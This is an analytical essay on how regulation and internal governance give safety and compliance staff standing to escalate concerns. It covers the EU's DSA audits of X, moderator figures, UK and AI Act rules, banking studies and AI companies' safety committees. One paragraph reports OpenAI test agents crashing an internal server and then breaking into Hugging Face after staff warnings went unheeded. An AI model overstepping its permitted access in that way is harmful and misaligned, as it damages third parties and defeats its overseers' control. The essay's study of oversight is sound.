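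Article 41 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces in full, requires each designated company to have a compliance function, made up of staff who check that the company meets its duties under the law. These staff must be independent of operations, so a compliance officer can't also run moderation or sell advertising. If she set the fraud threshold, for example, she would later have to judge her own decision.

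Unlike a moderator, who acts on posts and accounts, a compliance officer checks whether the company has identified its risks and taken reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The officer also advises managers and staff on the law, organises the yearly audit and deals with regulators.

The compliance function must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources" and access to the management body, which at most companies is the board of directors. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and may warn it about risks or breaches. The DSA does not give a head of trust and safety the same right, so that person may have to raise concerns through a chief operating officer with revenue targets.

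Under Article 41, the company can't remove the head of compliance unless the management body approves first. This protects her from a product executive who wants her gone. It gives her little protection from the directors themselves, who need nobody else's consent and don't have to publish a reason. The rule covers only the head, so it leaves her junior colleagues as easy to dismiss as any moderator or engineer.

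The company legally responsible for X under the EU's Digital Services Act is a subsidiary in Dublin. If executives at the American parent make the main product decisions, the subsidiary's compliance head could have excellent access to a board with little say over the product.

Article 41 also requires directors to approve the company's strategies for managing risk at least once a year, give risk management enough time, take an active part in decisions about it and provide adequate resources. Directors who had received a written warning about a risk would find it hard to claim that they had not been told.

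### Can she stop anything?

Article 41 doesn't expressly let anyone halt a feature or change a threshold. The more natural reading is that the head of compliance warns the directors and they decide what to do, because the article ties the compliance function's authority to monitoring and preserves the directors' own responsibilities when they are warned. A lawyer could argue that the article implies a power to act, because compliance officers' tasks include "ensuring" that the company takes effective measures against its risks, and nobody can ensure a result without some means of bringing it about.

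A compliance officer has more leverage before a launch. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires a company to assess the risks before deploying a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. If nobody has done the assessment, she can tell the board that launching would break the law. Once the assessment is done, the board can approve the launch if it considers the safeguards adequate.

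A hypothetical platform earns €10 billion a year and allows its fraud team to reduce that income by at most 0.1%, or €10 million. Meta's documents described a similar limit, though Meta denies that it was a hard one. The team has identified 4,000 advertisers who are almost certainly frauds and who each pay the platform €5,000 a year. It bans 2,000 of them, then stops because it has reached the cap.

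The head of compliance may not know about the cap, because it may appear only in a finance department's plan and Article 41 does not list documents she can demand. If she finds it, Articles 34 and 35 give her grounds to warn the board that the company knows of 2,000 likely frauds and leaves them running only because of the money they bring in. Article 34 includes the spread of illegal content, such as fraudulent ads, among its risks, and Article 35 lists changes to advertising systems and moderation resources among the possible remedies.

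The board has to consider her warning, but it may decide that the cap is proportionate. She can't ban the advertisers or raise the cap herself, but she can put her warning on record, where the auditor and the Commission may find it.

If the outside auditor then recommends removing the cap, Article 37 gives the platform a month to set out in writing how it will comply or to justify its refusal. The platform must later publish that document, although it may remove confidential parts. But Article 41 doesn't require the directors to give written reasons when they reject advice from their own head of compliance.

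The Commission can order changes and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which here would be €600 million. Banning the other 2,000 advertisers would cost €10 million a year, so even a 1.7% chance of the maximum fine would outweigh a year's savings from keeping the cap, and a board that took the risk seriously would drop it.

But enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its first DSA case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. If each remaining advertiser cheated ten people a month, 480,000 people would lose money over those two years.

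### What the auditors found

Every designated company must hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether it complies with the DSA. The auditor gives a conclusion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each obligation, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG compared 23 audits for 2025 and found 19 negative overall opinions, most of them for this reason. X's auditor gave no negative conclusion on any obligation it assessed, but issued a negative overall opinion because the Commission was still investigating several other obligations.

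Companies did much better on Article 41. KPMG reports that auditors gave a positive conclusion on each of the article's seven paragraphs in 88% to 96% of cases, and that all the negative conclusions concerned one unnamed platform. By contrast, 43% of the audit reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge it. KPMG is one of the main DSA auditors, so it is comparing audits in a market where it competes.

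The two audits of X show that a positive conclusion can mean little. In the first, published as X's *Independent Audit* (2024), FTI Consulting made no recommendations and concluded that X met all the requirements of Article 41(1). Yet in explaining that conclusion, FTI wrote that it was unclear whether the compliance staff had sufficient authority and stature, because the business side had repeatedly met their requests with delays. FTI thought the delays might have come from adapting to new rules.

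FTI went further in the summary of its audit of X, writing that the compliance function had "experienced challenges in asserting its authority" and needed more influence over decisions. It also found insufficient evidence that X's management took an active part in decisions about risk. Since the law requires the compliance function to have sufficient authority, "positive with comments" would have fitted these findings better. The officer had been in the job only since March 2024, which may explain some of FTI's leniency.

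X then replaced FTI. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) calls the choice noteworthy because FTI had written a relatively critical report. FTI was willing to give negative opinions on matters the Commission was still investigating, whereas the firms that did most early audits were trying to establish the opposite norm. A company can have ordinary reasons for changing its auditor, but an auditor has some reason to be lenient if it knows the client can replace it next year.

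The new auditor, BDO, was more positive about the compliance function. Its *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) gave a positive conclusion on all seven paragraphs of Article 41. To check whether the compliance staff had enough authority, BDO asked people at X, including the compliance staff, and inspected internal documents that set out their duties and their reporting line to the board. Its list of procedures doesn't include checking how the board or a product team responded to any warning.

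Even if those documents are accurate, the staff could still be losing every argument. BDO examined a later period than FTI, so X may also have fixed the problems FTI described. X's published procedures don't show which is true.

BDO also reached no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including the main ones on assessing and reducing systemic risk. A year earlier, FTI had called X's measures against such risks ineffective. BDO's audit therefore shows that X has a compliance officer with a reporting line, but not whether BDO thought X was controlling the risks she is supposed to monitor.

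Auditors also lack a common standard for how much authority is enough. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms define their own benchmarks. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final rules removed any suggestion that auditors should replace management's criteria with their own, though auditors may comment on management's choice. A platform could, for example, define "sufficient authority" as four meetings with the board a year and pass the audit by holding those meetings.

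### Who decides an appeal

The DSA says more about the company's decisions on individual posts. Under Article 20(6), a platform must decide users' complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This rule also covers platforms with far fewer than 45 million users, although small firms are generally exempt. A reviewer who reads every complaint would satisfy the supervision requirement, but a company might argue that a person who approves software's suggestions in bulk does too.

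Appeals change many outcomes, though people may not decide all of them. The European Commission says platforms have reversed about 50 million moderation decisions, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed through the platforms' internal systems. Users probably appeal when they have a good case, so the error rate among all decisions is likely to be much lower. Each reversal restores a post or an account, but the DSA doesn't require a company to adjust the threshold that produced the mistake.

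According to the same page, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. The person handling an appeal is therefore mostly applying the company's rules, even if she thinks they are bad.

At X, people reviewed the appeals, and FTI's audit found that overturned cases received an additional peer review. Checking reversals may prevent careless ones, but if X checks rejected appeals less thoroughly, reviewers have an incentive to let the original decision stand, as Sterz and colleagues warned. Checking a random sample of both outcomes would avoid that incentive.

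### How many moderators there are

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report every six months how many people they assign to moderation in the EU for each official language. They must also report the moderators' qualifications, training and support, and the accuracy of moderation in each language. The article sets no minimum number of moderators, and the number TikTok reports has fallen steeply.

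| Period | TikTok's moderators for the EU |
| --- | --- |
| October to December 2023 | 6,287 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,354 |
| Second half of 2025 | 3,674 |
| First half of 2026 | 3,738 |

The two earlier figures come from Kroet's *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (2024). The latest comes from Social Media Today, which reports that it was 64 higher than in the previous half-year. The number fell by 41% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Layoffs like the one in Berlin presumably account for some of the fall. A change in counting may also account for some of it, because platforms published their first reports using a common template in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

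TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, as Social Media Today also reports. People therefore took part in roughly 6 million removals, or about 13 per moderator per working day. If moderators watch 800 to 1,000 videos a day, as those in Berlin said they did, most of those videos must stay online or lead to something other than removal. A company could double its moderators' workload without changing the removal figures.

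Comparing companies is harder. X reported 1,849 moderators but said they were "not specifically designated to only work on EU matters", according to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*. Comparing that number with TikTok's would therefore overstate X's staffing for Europe. FTI's audit found that X's reporting gave the number of moderators for each language but lacked detail on their qualifications and didn't break down accuracy by language.

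The breakdown by language is probably the most useful part, because a safety manager asking for Portuguese speakers can now cite her company's own published figures. Kroet noted that in 2024 TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, and had cut moderators for English, French and German while adding others with no assigned language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six platforms and found that the smaller ones left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators than English.

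The reports are less informative about what those moderators achieve. INACH compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that X's did not meaningfully link the number of hate speech reports to the number of items it removed. None of the figures that Article 42 requires would show whether moderators had any say over rules or thresholds.

### What the Commission has enforced

KPMG reports that by January 2026 the Commission had sent companies 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had concluded three of them, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its failures on transparency and data access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with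 Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Commission does not appear to have based any decision in 2025 or 2026 on the independence of a compliance function or the number of moderators. It came closest in June 2025, when it preliminarily found that the shopping platform AliExpress had underestimated the risk of illegal products, given the limited resources of its moderation systems. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's suspicions, and the company can reply before any decision.

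In October 2025 the Commission objected, in preliminary findings, to how Facebook and Instagram let users challenge moderation decisions, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). It said users appeared unable to explain their side or add evidence. If so, the human reviewer whom Article 20 requires may have little more information than the software had.

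In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the design of teenagers' accounts on TikTok breached the Digital Services Act. Minors could make their accounts public, and TikTok could recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). A TikTok employee who wants safer default settings can now tell her managers that the regulator agrees, which probably helps her more than Article 41 does.

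### Britain's named person

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers many more services than Article 41 does, including small ones. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, recommends measures in codes of practice. A company that follows a code counts as complying with the duties that code covers, but it may use other measures if it can show that they meet the same duties.

Under Ofcom's code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, every service should name a person who is accountable to its most senior governing body for the duties on illegal content, reporting and complaints. This person must explain and justify the company's actions to that body. At large services, broadly those with more than seven million monthly users in Britain, the governing body should also review at least once a year how the company is managing the risks. Large services with several kinds of risk should have an internal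 team that checks whether the safeguards work.

The code is more specific than the DSA about moderators. Every service should have a moderation function that reviews suspected illegal content and takes it down swiftly. Services that are large or face several risks should also set targets for speed and accuracy, train their moderators, and provide enough resources to apply their policies and meet those targets. When they plan staffing, they should allow for surges in demand and for the languages their British users need.

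These measures would give a head of moderation a stronger case for funding than Article 41 gives a compliance officer. Suppose her company aims to review reports of threats within 24 hours but takes three days. She can tell the governing body that it hasn't provided enough money to meet its own target. But the company chooses the target, so it could extend it to four days instead of increasing funding.

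The named person also differs from the EU's head of compliance because Ofcom's code doesn't require her to be independent of operations. She could be the executive who runs the product, with the power to change a threshold and a bonus that depends on leaving it unchanged. The EU officer can criticise that executive's decision but can't make it herself. A company that operates in both the EU and the UK may need both people, and might get good results if they disagree openly in front of the board.

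The British Act includes criminal penalties for some individuals. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. If the company commits an offence by failing to answer, prosecutors can charge that manager unless she took reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives her a personal reason to insist on accurate figures, even against a superior's wishes, but no power over the product. Companies face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

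Ofcom's early fines were for simpler failures. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering information requests, and in December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. Neither case tested whether a company had given its named person enough influence or its moderators enough resources. Ofcom's investigation into Grok is more relevant to those questions because it covers X's risk assessment.

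### The AI Act's overseers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has the strongest wording on people who oversee software. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate, those overseeing it should be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or a similar procedure. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

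Together, these articles closely match the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. A reviewer with Article 14's powers over TikTok's classifier could stop it when it started removing harmless videos.

This law won't give her those powers, because content moderation is not on its list of high-risk uses. The list covers areas such as biometric identification, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. A classifier that removes posts is not high-risk merely because it affects millions of people. The software that OpenAI uses to flag violent conversations probably falls outside the policing category, since that category covers systems that the police use or that others use on their behalf, and OpenAI runs the software for its own purposes.

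The employment category could still cover moderators as workers, because it includes software that employers use to monitor and evaluate staff. Ouazar said that AI monitored her all day at TikTok in London, where EU law doesn't apply. If a company used such a system to assess moderators in Dublin, it would probably have to assign someone with authority to oversee it. The moderators would then have a legal claim to human oversight of the software that assesses their speed, but the company wouldn't have to assign such an overseer to the software that assesses videos.

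That protection does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including employment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Paperwork

Critics can argue that such laws mainly produce documents, and the audits of X are good evidence for this. BDO established that the right charters and reporting lines existed. KPMG found that auditors' remaining concerns about Article 41 were mostly gaps in documentation and governance, such as missing approvals or too little evidence of the function's role. Google (2025), itself under audit, made the related complaint that a negative conclusion might relate only to how a platform "merely documents compliance". If so, a company can improve its result by hiring people to write documentation while leaving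 the fraud team's cap unchanged.

The documents do have some value, because outsiders can read them. The DSA made X hire an auditor and publish the report, which is how the public knows that X's business side delayed its compliance staff. Article 42 requires TikTok to publish its moderator numbers, which is how the public knows that they fell by 41% in Europe. But Meta's limit on its fraud team became public only through leaked documents. A written warning also gives a regulator something to ask about, and makes it riskier for directors to ignore the person who wrote it.

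Auditors could make the paperwork more useful by tracking decisions instead of reviewing charters. For every warning that compliance staff gave in a year, they could record who received it, what changed and how long that took. Suppose they found 40 warnings, of which managers acted on 30 within a month, rejected six with reasons and never answered four. The four unanswered warnings would be better evidence of the function's authority than its place on an organisation chart. Auditors would still miss any warning that staff were too afraid to write down, and Article 41 does little to help those staff. Whether they could safely take their concerns to a regulator depends on separate whistleblower protection laws.

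## What would give safety staff the standing to escalate

Banks, hospitals and oil companies have employed people to object to dangerous decisions for much longer than online services have, so their experience helps in judging the usual proposals for safety staff, such as a line to the board or the power to stop a product. The best measurements come from banking, because the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested many risk departments at once.

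### A line to the board

A bank's chief risk officer monitors how much the bank could lose on its loans and investments. If she reports to the chief executive, he can keep her warnings from the directors. If she reports to the board, the directors hear her warnings even when he argues against them. Her reporting line therefore affects whether her advice stands, because it determines who can set it aside.

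In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the share returns of American banks from July 2007 to December 2008. They had basic data on 372 banks but could establish whom the risk officer reported to at only 85, mostly larger ones. In 2006 the officer reported to the board at seven of these 85 banks and to the chief executive at six. The rest had neither arrangement, in many cases probably because they had no such officer.

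The 85 banks lost an average of 26% of their share value. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better, and banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse, than banks with neither arrangement.

Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no detectable difference to a bank's returns. Returns were about 31 points lower at banks whose board had a risk committee than at those without one, but each additional meeting a year was associated with a return nearly 5 points higher. On those estimates, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than one without a committee, and the average committee met about four times.

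With only seven banks in the group, a single bank that did 50 points better for some unrelated reason would raise the average by 7 points. Aebi and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the reporting line from that of whatever led a bank to choose it. A cautious bank might give its risk officer access to the board and also avoid bad mortgages.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, had more years of data to work with. They studied 72 bank holding companies, which owned 78% of American banking assets at the end of 2007, and scored the strength and independence of each one's risk management. The score combines six facts:

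- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether she is an executive officer
- whether she is among the five best-paid executives
- how her pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than average

The score measures her standing by things other than whom she reports to. Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk by the average fall in its shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had falls about 11% smaller during it, along with fewer bad loans and higher profits. They also seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that difference disappeared after a fuller adjustment for size.

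Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, which removes lasting differences in culture between banks. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its average fall on bad days the following year was about 13% smaller, or roughly 4.1% instead of 4.7%. But a bank that was becoming more cautious might have strengthened its risk department and sold its risky assets at the same time. Further tests suggested that this could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli think it explains part of it and say the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

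Letting safety staff report directly to the board would probably achieve less at an online platform than at a bank. A bank's shareholders may lose their own money if it ignores its risk officer, but most of the losses from ignoring a platform's fraud team fall on users, so directors have less reason to listen. Fines or lawsuits could change this by making the harm expensive for the company too.

*Advancing Trust & Safety* (Evans, 2025), a report for the children's rights group 5Rights, recommends that the head of trust and safety report directly to the chief executive. Evans, who once worked at TikTok, drew on the testimony of people in the field. Her proposal would help a team that now reports to the head of a product. But this arrangement did worst in the banks, and it would not have helped Meta's safety staff with a decision that Zuckerberg had reportedly made himself. Article 41 of the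 EU's Digital Services Act, which has the head of compliance report to the board, is closer to the arrangement that did best.

### The power to stop

Stop authority lets someone halt a process first and argue about it afterwards. American rules for offshore drilling require operators to give everyone on a rig the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. This lets workers change what happens, at least until a manager restarts the job.

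Regulators wrote that rule after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people in 2010. The rig's owner, Transocean, had already told its workers to interrupt unsafe operations. But when the safety consultancy Lloyd's Register interviewed the crew a few weeks before the explosion, only about half felt they could report a risky action without fear of reprisal, according to The New York Times. Crew members blamed decisions at the Houston office more than their managers on the rig. So a worker may not use her authority to stop a job even if she trusts her on-site supervisor.

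A worker who stops a job has the same problem as the safety team, because people can see the disruption but not the harm it prevented. A reviewer has even more reason to hesitate if they work for a contractor that could lose the client.

Evans wants safety staff to have a mandate to "modify, delay, halt, or withdraw" products whose risks the company hasn't reduced enough. That is much broader than the drilling rule, and people would constantly dispute what counts as "enough". A narrower power might let the head of safety pause one feature, or hold one group of adverts, for two weeks.

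*Building and Governing AI Systems* (Yoo, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) explains that in England's health service, both the maker of health software and the organisation that installs it must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer. The officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration, who signs the system's safety documentation and is accountable for it. The documentation includes a log of hazards and a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the software is safe enough to use.

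Suppose new prescribing software sometimes shows a doctor the previous patient's allergies. The hospital's safety officer records the hazard, rates how likely and how serious it is, and asks for a repair. If a manager wants to start using the software anyway, the officer can refuse to approve the safety case, and the hospital would have trouble showing that it had met the standard. Signing something reckless could put her professional registration at risk, which gives her a reason to refuse that her manager can't take away. Trust and safety staff have no professional licence, so they can't refuse on those grounds.

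The officer still depends on other people to pay for the repair. Yoo and colleagues describe the role but offer no evidence that it has made software safer. They also cite interviews with staff who review AI products for fairness. These reviewers' influence depended on support from the rest of the organisation.

### Budgets, targets and pay

If a product manager pays for the safety team, she can weaken it by giving it too few engineers, without refusing any of its proposals. Evans proposes that companies base the team's resources on its leaders' own assessment of what they need. Evans also proposes company-wide safety targets with the same status as other business goals, and pay for safety staff that is equivalent to their colleagues' but calculated separately. Before making staff cuts that could affect safety, a company would have to assess the risk and tell its regulators.

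These measures mostly improve what staff can see and change. The evidence that they work is indirect. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research in which mortgage lenders had fewer defaults when their risk managers received a larger share of the total pay going to top executives. But high pay may be a sign that a company already listens to its risk managers.

A bigger budget also does little if another rule limits what the team may do with it, as Meta's reported revenue guardrail did. Whoever sets the safety budget should therefore also decide how much revenue the company may lose through enforcement. Otherwise, the product side can fund the team but refuse to accept the lost revenue.

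### A deadline and a written reason

Ong, in *Mapping the Ethical Dimensions of Trust & Safety Work*, argues that a company which values disagreement but has no procedure for it will drift towards whatever causes the least trouble. His suggestions include appointing someone to argue against an important decision, requiring more than one person to approve it, and making decision-makers answer the strongest counterargument first. Evans proposes that companies keep written records of safety advice, including advice that leaders reject.

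Neither proposal sets a deadline, so an executive can defeat an objection by not answering it. A better rule would give a named executive seven days to reply. If the executive didn't reply, the safety team's proposal would take effect. The executive could still refuse, but only by making a decision that others could examine. At Meta, staff who wanted parental controls heard only that the choice was a "Mark decision", and the plan for worldwide advertiser verification ended without a recorded reason.

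If a rule requires only a one-sentence reason, people can satisfy it with a stock phrase such as "We have considered the risk and find it acceptable." A useful reason includes a prediction that somebody can check a month later, such as fewer than 50 complaints a week.

Lawyers may resist written refusals because they can turn up in court, as Meta's internal messages did in New Mexico. Managers might then prefer to discuss safety by telephone. A company could reduce that problem by treating a missing record as a breach of its rules, but executives would have to be willing to enforce this. Ong and Evans base these ideas on experience in the field, and neither reports a trial of them.

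### Protection from dismissal, and whistleblower law

An employer can get around a rule against punishing objectors by giving another reason for a dismissal or by abolishing the whole team. In the disputes at OpenAI and TikTok, the two sides disagree about why people lost their jobs, and the employer holds most of the records. How well such a rule protects staff therefore depends heavily on whether the employer or the worker has to prove why the job was lost.

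California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced AI models. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or breaches of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also accept anonymous internal reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors about reports every quarter.

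The law defines danger narrowly. A catastrophic risk must involve something like help with making biological weapons, or a model escaping its developer's control. It must also threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage. An investigator's concern about one user planning a shooting would probably fall outside this definition, as would a fraud analyst's concern about scam ads.

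The analyst might rely on an older California law that protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. But if a revenue limit turns out to be legal, the law may not protect someone who reports it. Whistleblower laws are mostly designed for people who discover an offence, but safety staff often object to lawful decisions that they think are bad.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more kinds of workers, including the staff of contractors and subcontractors. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If someone is treated badly after reporting, the employer must show that it acted for another, justified reason. The European Commission also runs online tools that insiders can use to report breaches of the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

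However, having a place to send a report doesn't guarantee protection. The directive covers only listed areas of EU law. It covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but the list doesn't seem to name the Digital Services Act. A TikTok moderator in Dublin who reports a breach of that act might have to show that her report also concerned consumer or data protection, or rely on national law.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would let employees and contractors complain to the Department of Labor and seek their jobs back if they suffered retaliation for reporting AI dangers or violations.

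### What AI companies have agreed to

OpenAI's strongest internal check came out of its restructuring. A nonprofit controls the company that builds and sells its models. Before allowing the restructuring, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments, which the Delaware Department of Justice lists in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

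Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Fortune (2025) reports that he can attend all the company board's meetings and see its information about AI safety decisions. When OpenAI announced the committee in its present form, the other members were Quora's chief executive, a retired general and a former Sony executive.

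The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the restructuring. The group welcomed the testimony but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee acted.

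Their report is more critical of the committee's independence. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second. The committee's members work part-time, and the lawyers found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. It is also unclear what OpenAI counts as a safety and security issue, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could have ruled on adult mode or on when to call the police.

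The attack on Hugging Face shows how a committee with power over a model can still miss the decision that matters. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test on 27 June 2026 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. The power to halt releases was of little use by then, because the model did its damage during testing.

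The attorneys general can try to enforce OpenAI's commitments to them, but an employee can't. Under SB 53, a developer also faces penalties if it breaks its published safety framework. But OpenAI wrote a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with that law, so the stronger promises in its older Preparedness Framework are harder to enforce. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a weaker version of the old one. For example, the new one leaves out the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger.

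Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a responsible scaling officer. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer and the chief executive approve decisions to train or release models, and the officer must tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Employees can report breaches to the officer anonymously. Complaints about the officer can go to a director instead. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He has far more influence than an ordinary compliance manager, but he also helps lead the research he has to judge.

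Anthropic does not appear to have reported that the officer ever refused a release. It adopted the policy voluntarily and can rewrite it, as it did in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a laboratory but is employed elsewhere could hear a researcher's doubts without fearing for her own job. She could also ask to see warnings that managers had rejected. But access alone would not give her the power to stop anything, and a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can also remove them.

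The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed later that month covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. If a company followed it, a staff member with an objection could raise it with more people, but the accord gives her no right to an answer.

### One warning, step by step

A hypothetical video service in Dublin has adopted all these mechanisms. A reviewer employed by a contractor notices adults asking teenagers to move their conversations to a private app. The classifier scores these messages just below the threshold for review, and about 40 teenagers receive one every day.

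| Day | What happens | Who can stop the warning | What keeps it moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The reviewer reports 30 examples | Her team leader at the contractor | A copy goes straight to the service's safety team |
| 3 | An analyst checks 1,000 messages from just below the threshold and finds 200 grooming attempts | Whoever controls access to the data | The safety team has its own analysts and data access |
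| 4 | The head of safety has the service hold such messages for human review | Nobody, for 14 days | Stop authority |
| 11 | The product executive refuses to make the change permanent | The executive, if the refusal were final | A seven-day deadline, after which a refusal goes to the board |
| 18 | The board's risk committee decides | The directors | A direct line to the board and a duty to give reasons |
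| 108 | If the board refused, a regulator that received a report on day 18 gives feedback | The regulator, by closing the case | Whistleblower protection |
| Up to 365 | An outside auditor checks what happened to the warning | The company, by withholding the records | A legal duty to open them |

About 160 teenagers receive a message before the head of safety acts. If she had to wait for the risk committee, 720 would. If the committee met only once a quarter and the warning came just after a meeting, about 3,600 would. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the temporary stop on day 4. A whistleblower's report might eventually change the rule, but would do little for the teenagers who receive messages in the meantime.

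The executive has some reason to refuse, since four out of five of the held messages are innocent and a teenager waiting for a reply from an adult cousin will be annoyed. Because he has to put that reason in writing, the safety team can respond to it. The team could propose holding only messages from adults who have contacted many teenagers they don't know, so the cousin's messages would not be held.

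The contractor could still quietly move the reviewer to another client. The EU directive might protect her if her report concerned an area of law it covers. She would also have a dated copy of her warning, which most moderators lack when they raise a problem in conversation.

### Too cautious, or left with the blame

A veto could make safety staff too cautious. Everyone will know if the head of safety approves a feature that hurts someone, but hardly anyone will notice if she blocks one that would have helped people, so she has a reason to say no too often.

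The banking studies only partly address this. Aebi and colleagues warn that stronger risk officers may lower a bank's returns in normal times. Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between their score and share returns outside the crisis, but over the whole period, banks with higher scores tended to have higher profits relative to assets. That would be surprising if strong risk officers were making banks turn away a lot of good business. The problem on the Deepwater Horizon was that workers were afraid to speak up, and Kolter's testimony doesn't suggest that OpenAI's committee delays models casually.

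Making stops temporary would also help, because staff can reasonably pause a feature on much weaker evidence than they would need to cancel it. Suppose releasing a harmful feature and permanently cancelling a harmless one each do 100 units of damage. Cancelling makes sense only if the feature is more likely than not to be harmful. Now suppose a two-week pause does 4 units of damage and is long enough to find out whether the feature is harmful. Pausing makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above 4%.

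If pauses are worthwhile at a 5% chance of harm, 19 out of 20 such pauses will find nothing wrong. A chief executive who counted those as mistakes would teach a safety officer to wait for certainty. He could instead compare the total cost of her pauses with the harm they prevented, and ask why if she had paused nothing for a year.

The worry that an executive will blame the head of safety for a launch she had the power to stop is harder to dismiss. That would be unfair if she had two days to review 40 features. Like Elish's operators, she would be taking the blame for systems she could not control. Her approval should therefore state what her team tested and what it had no time to test. The executive who decides to launch should sign separately for the untested risks, because he set the date.
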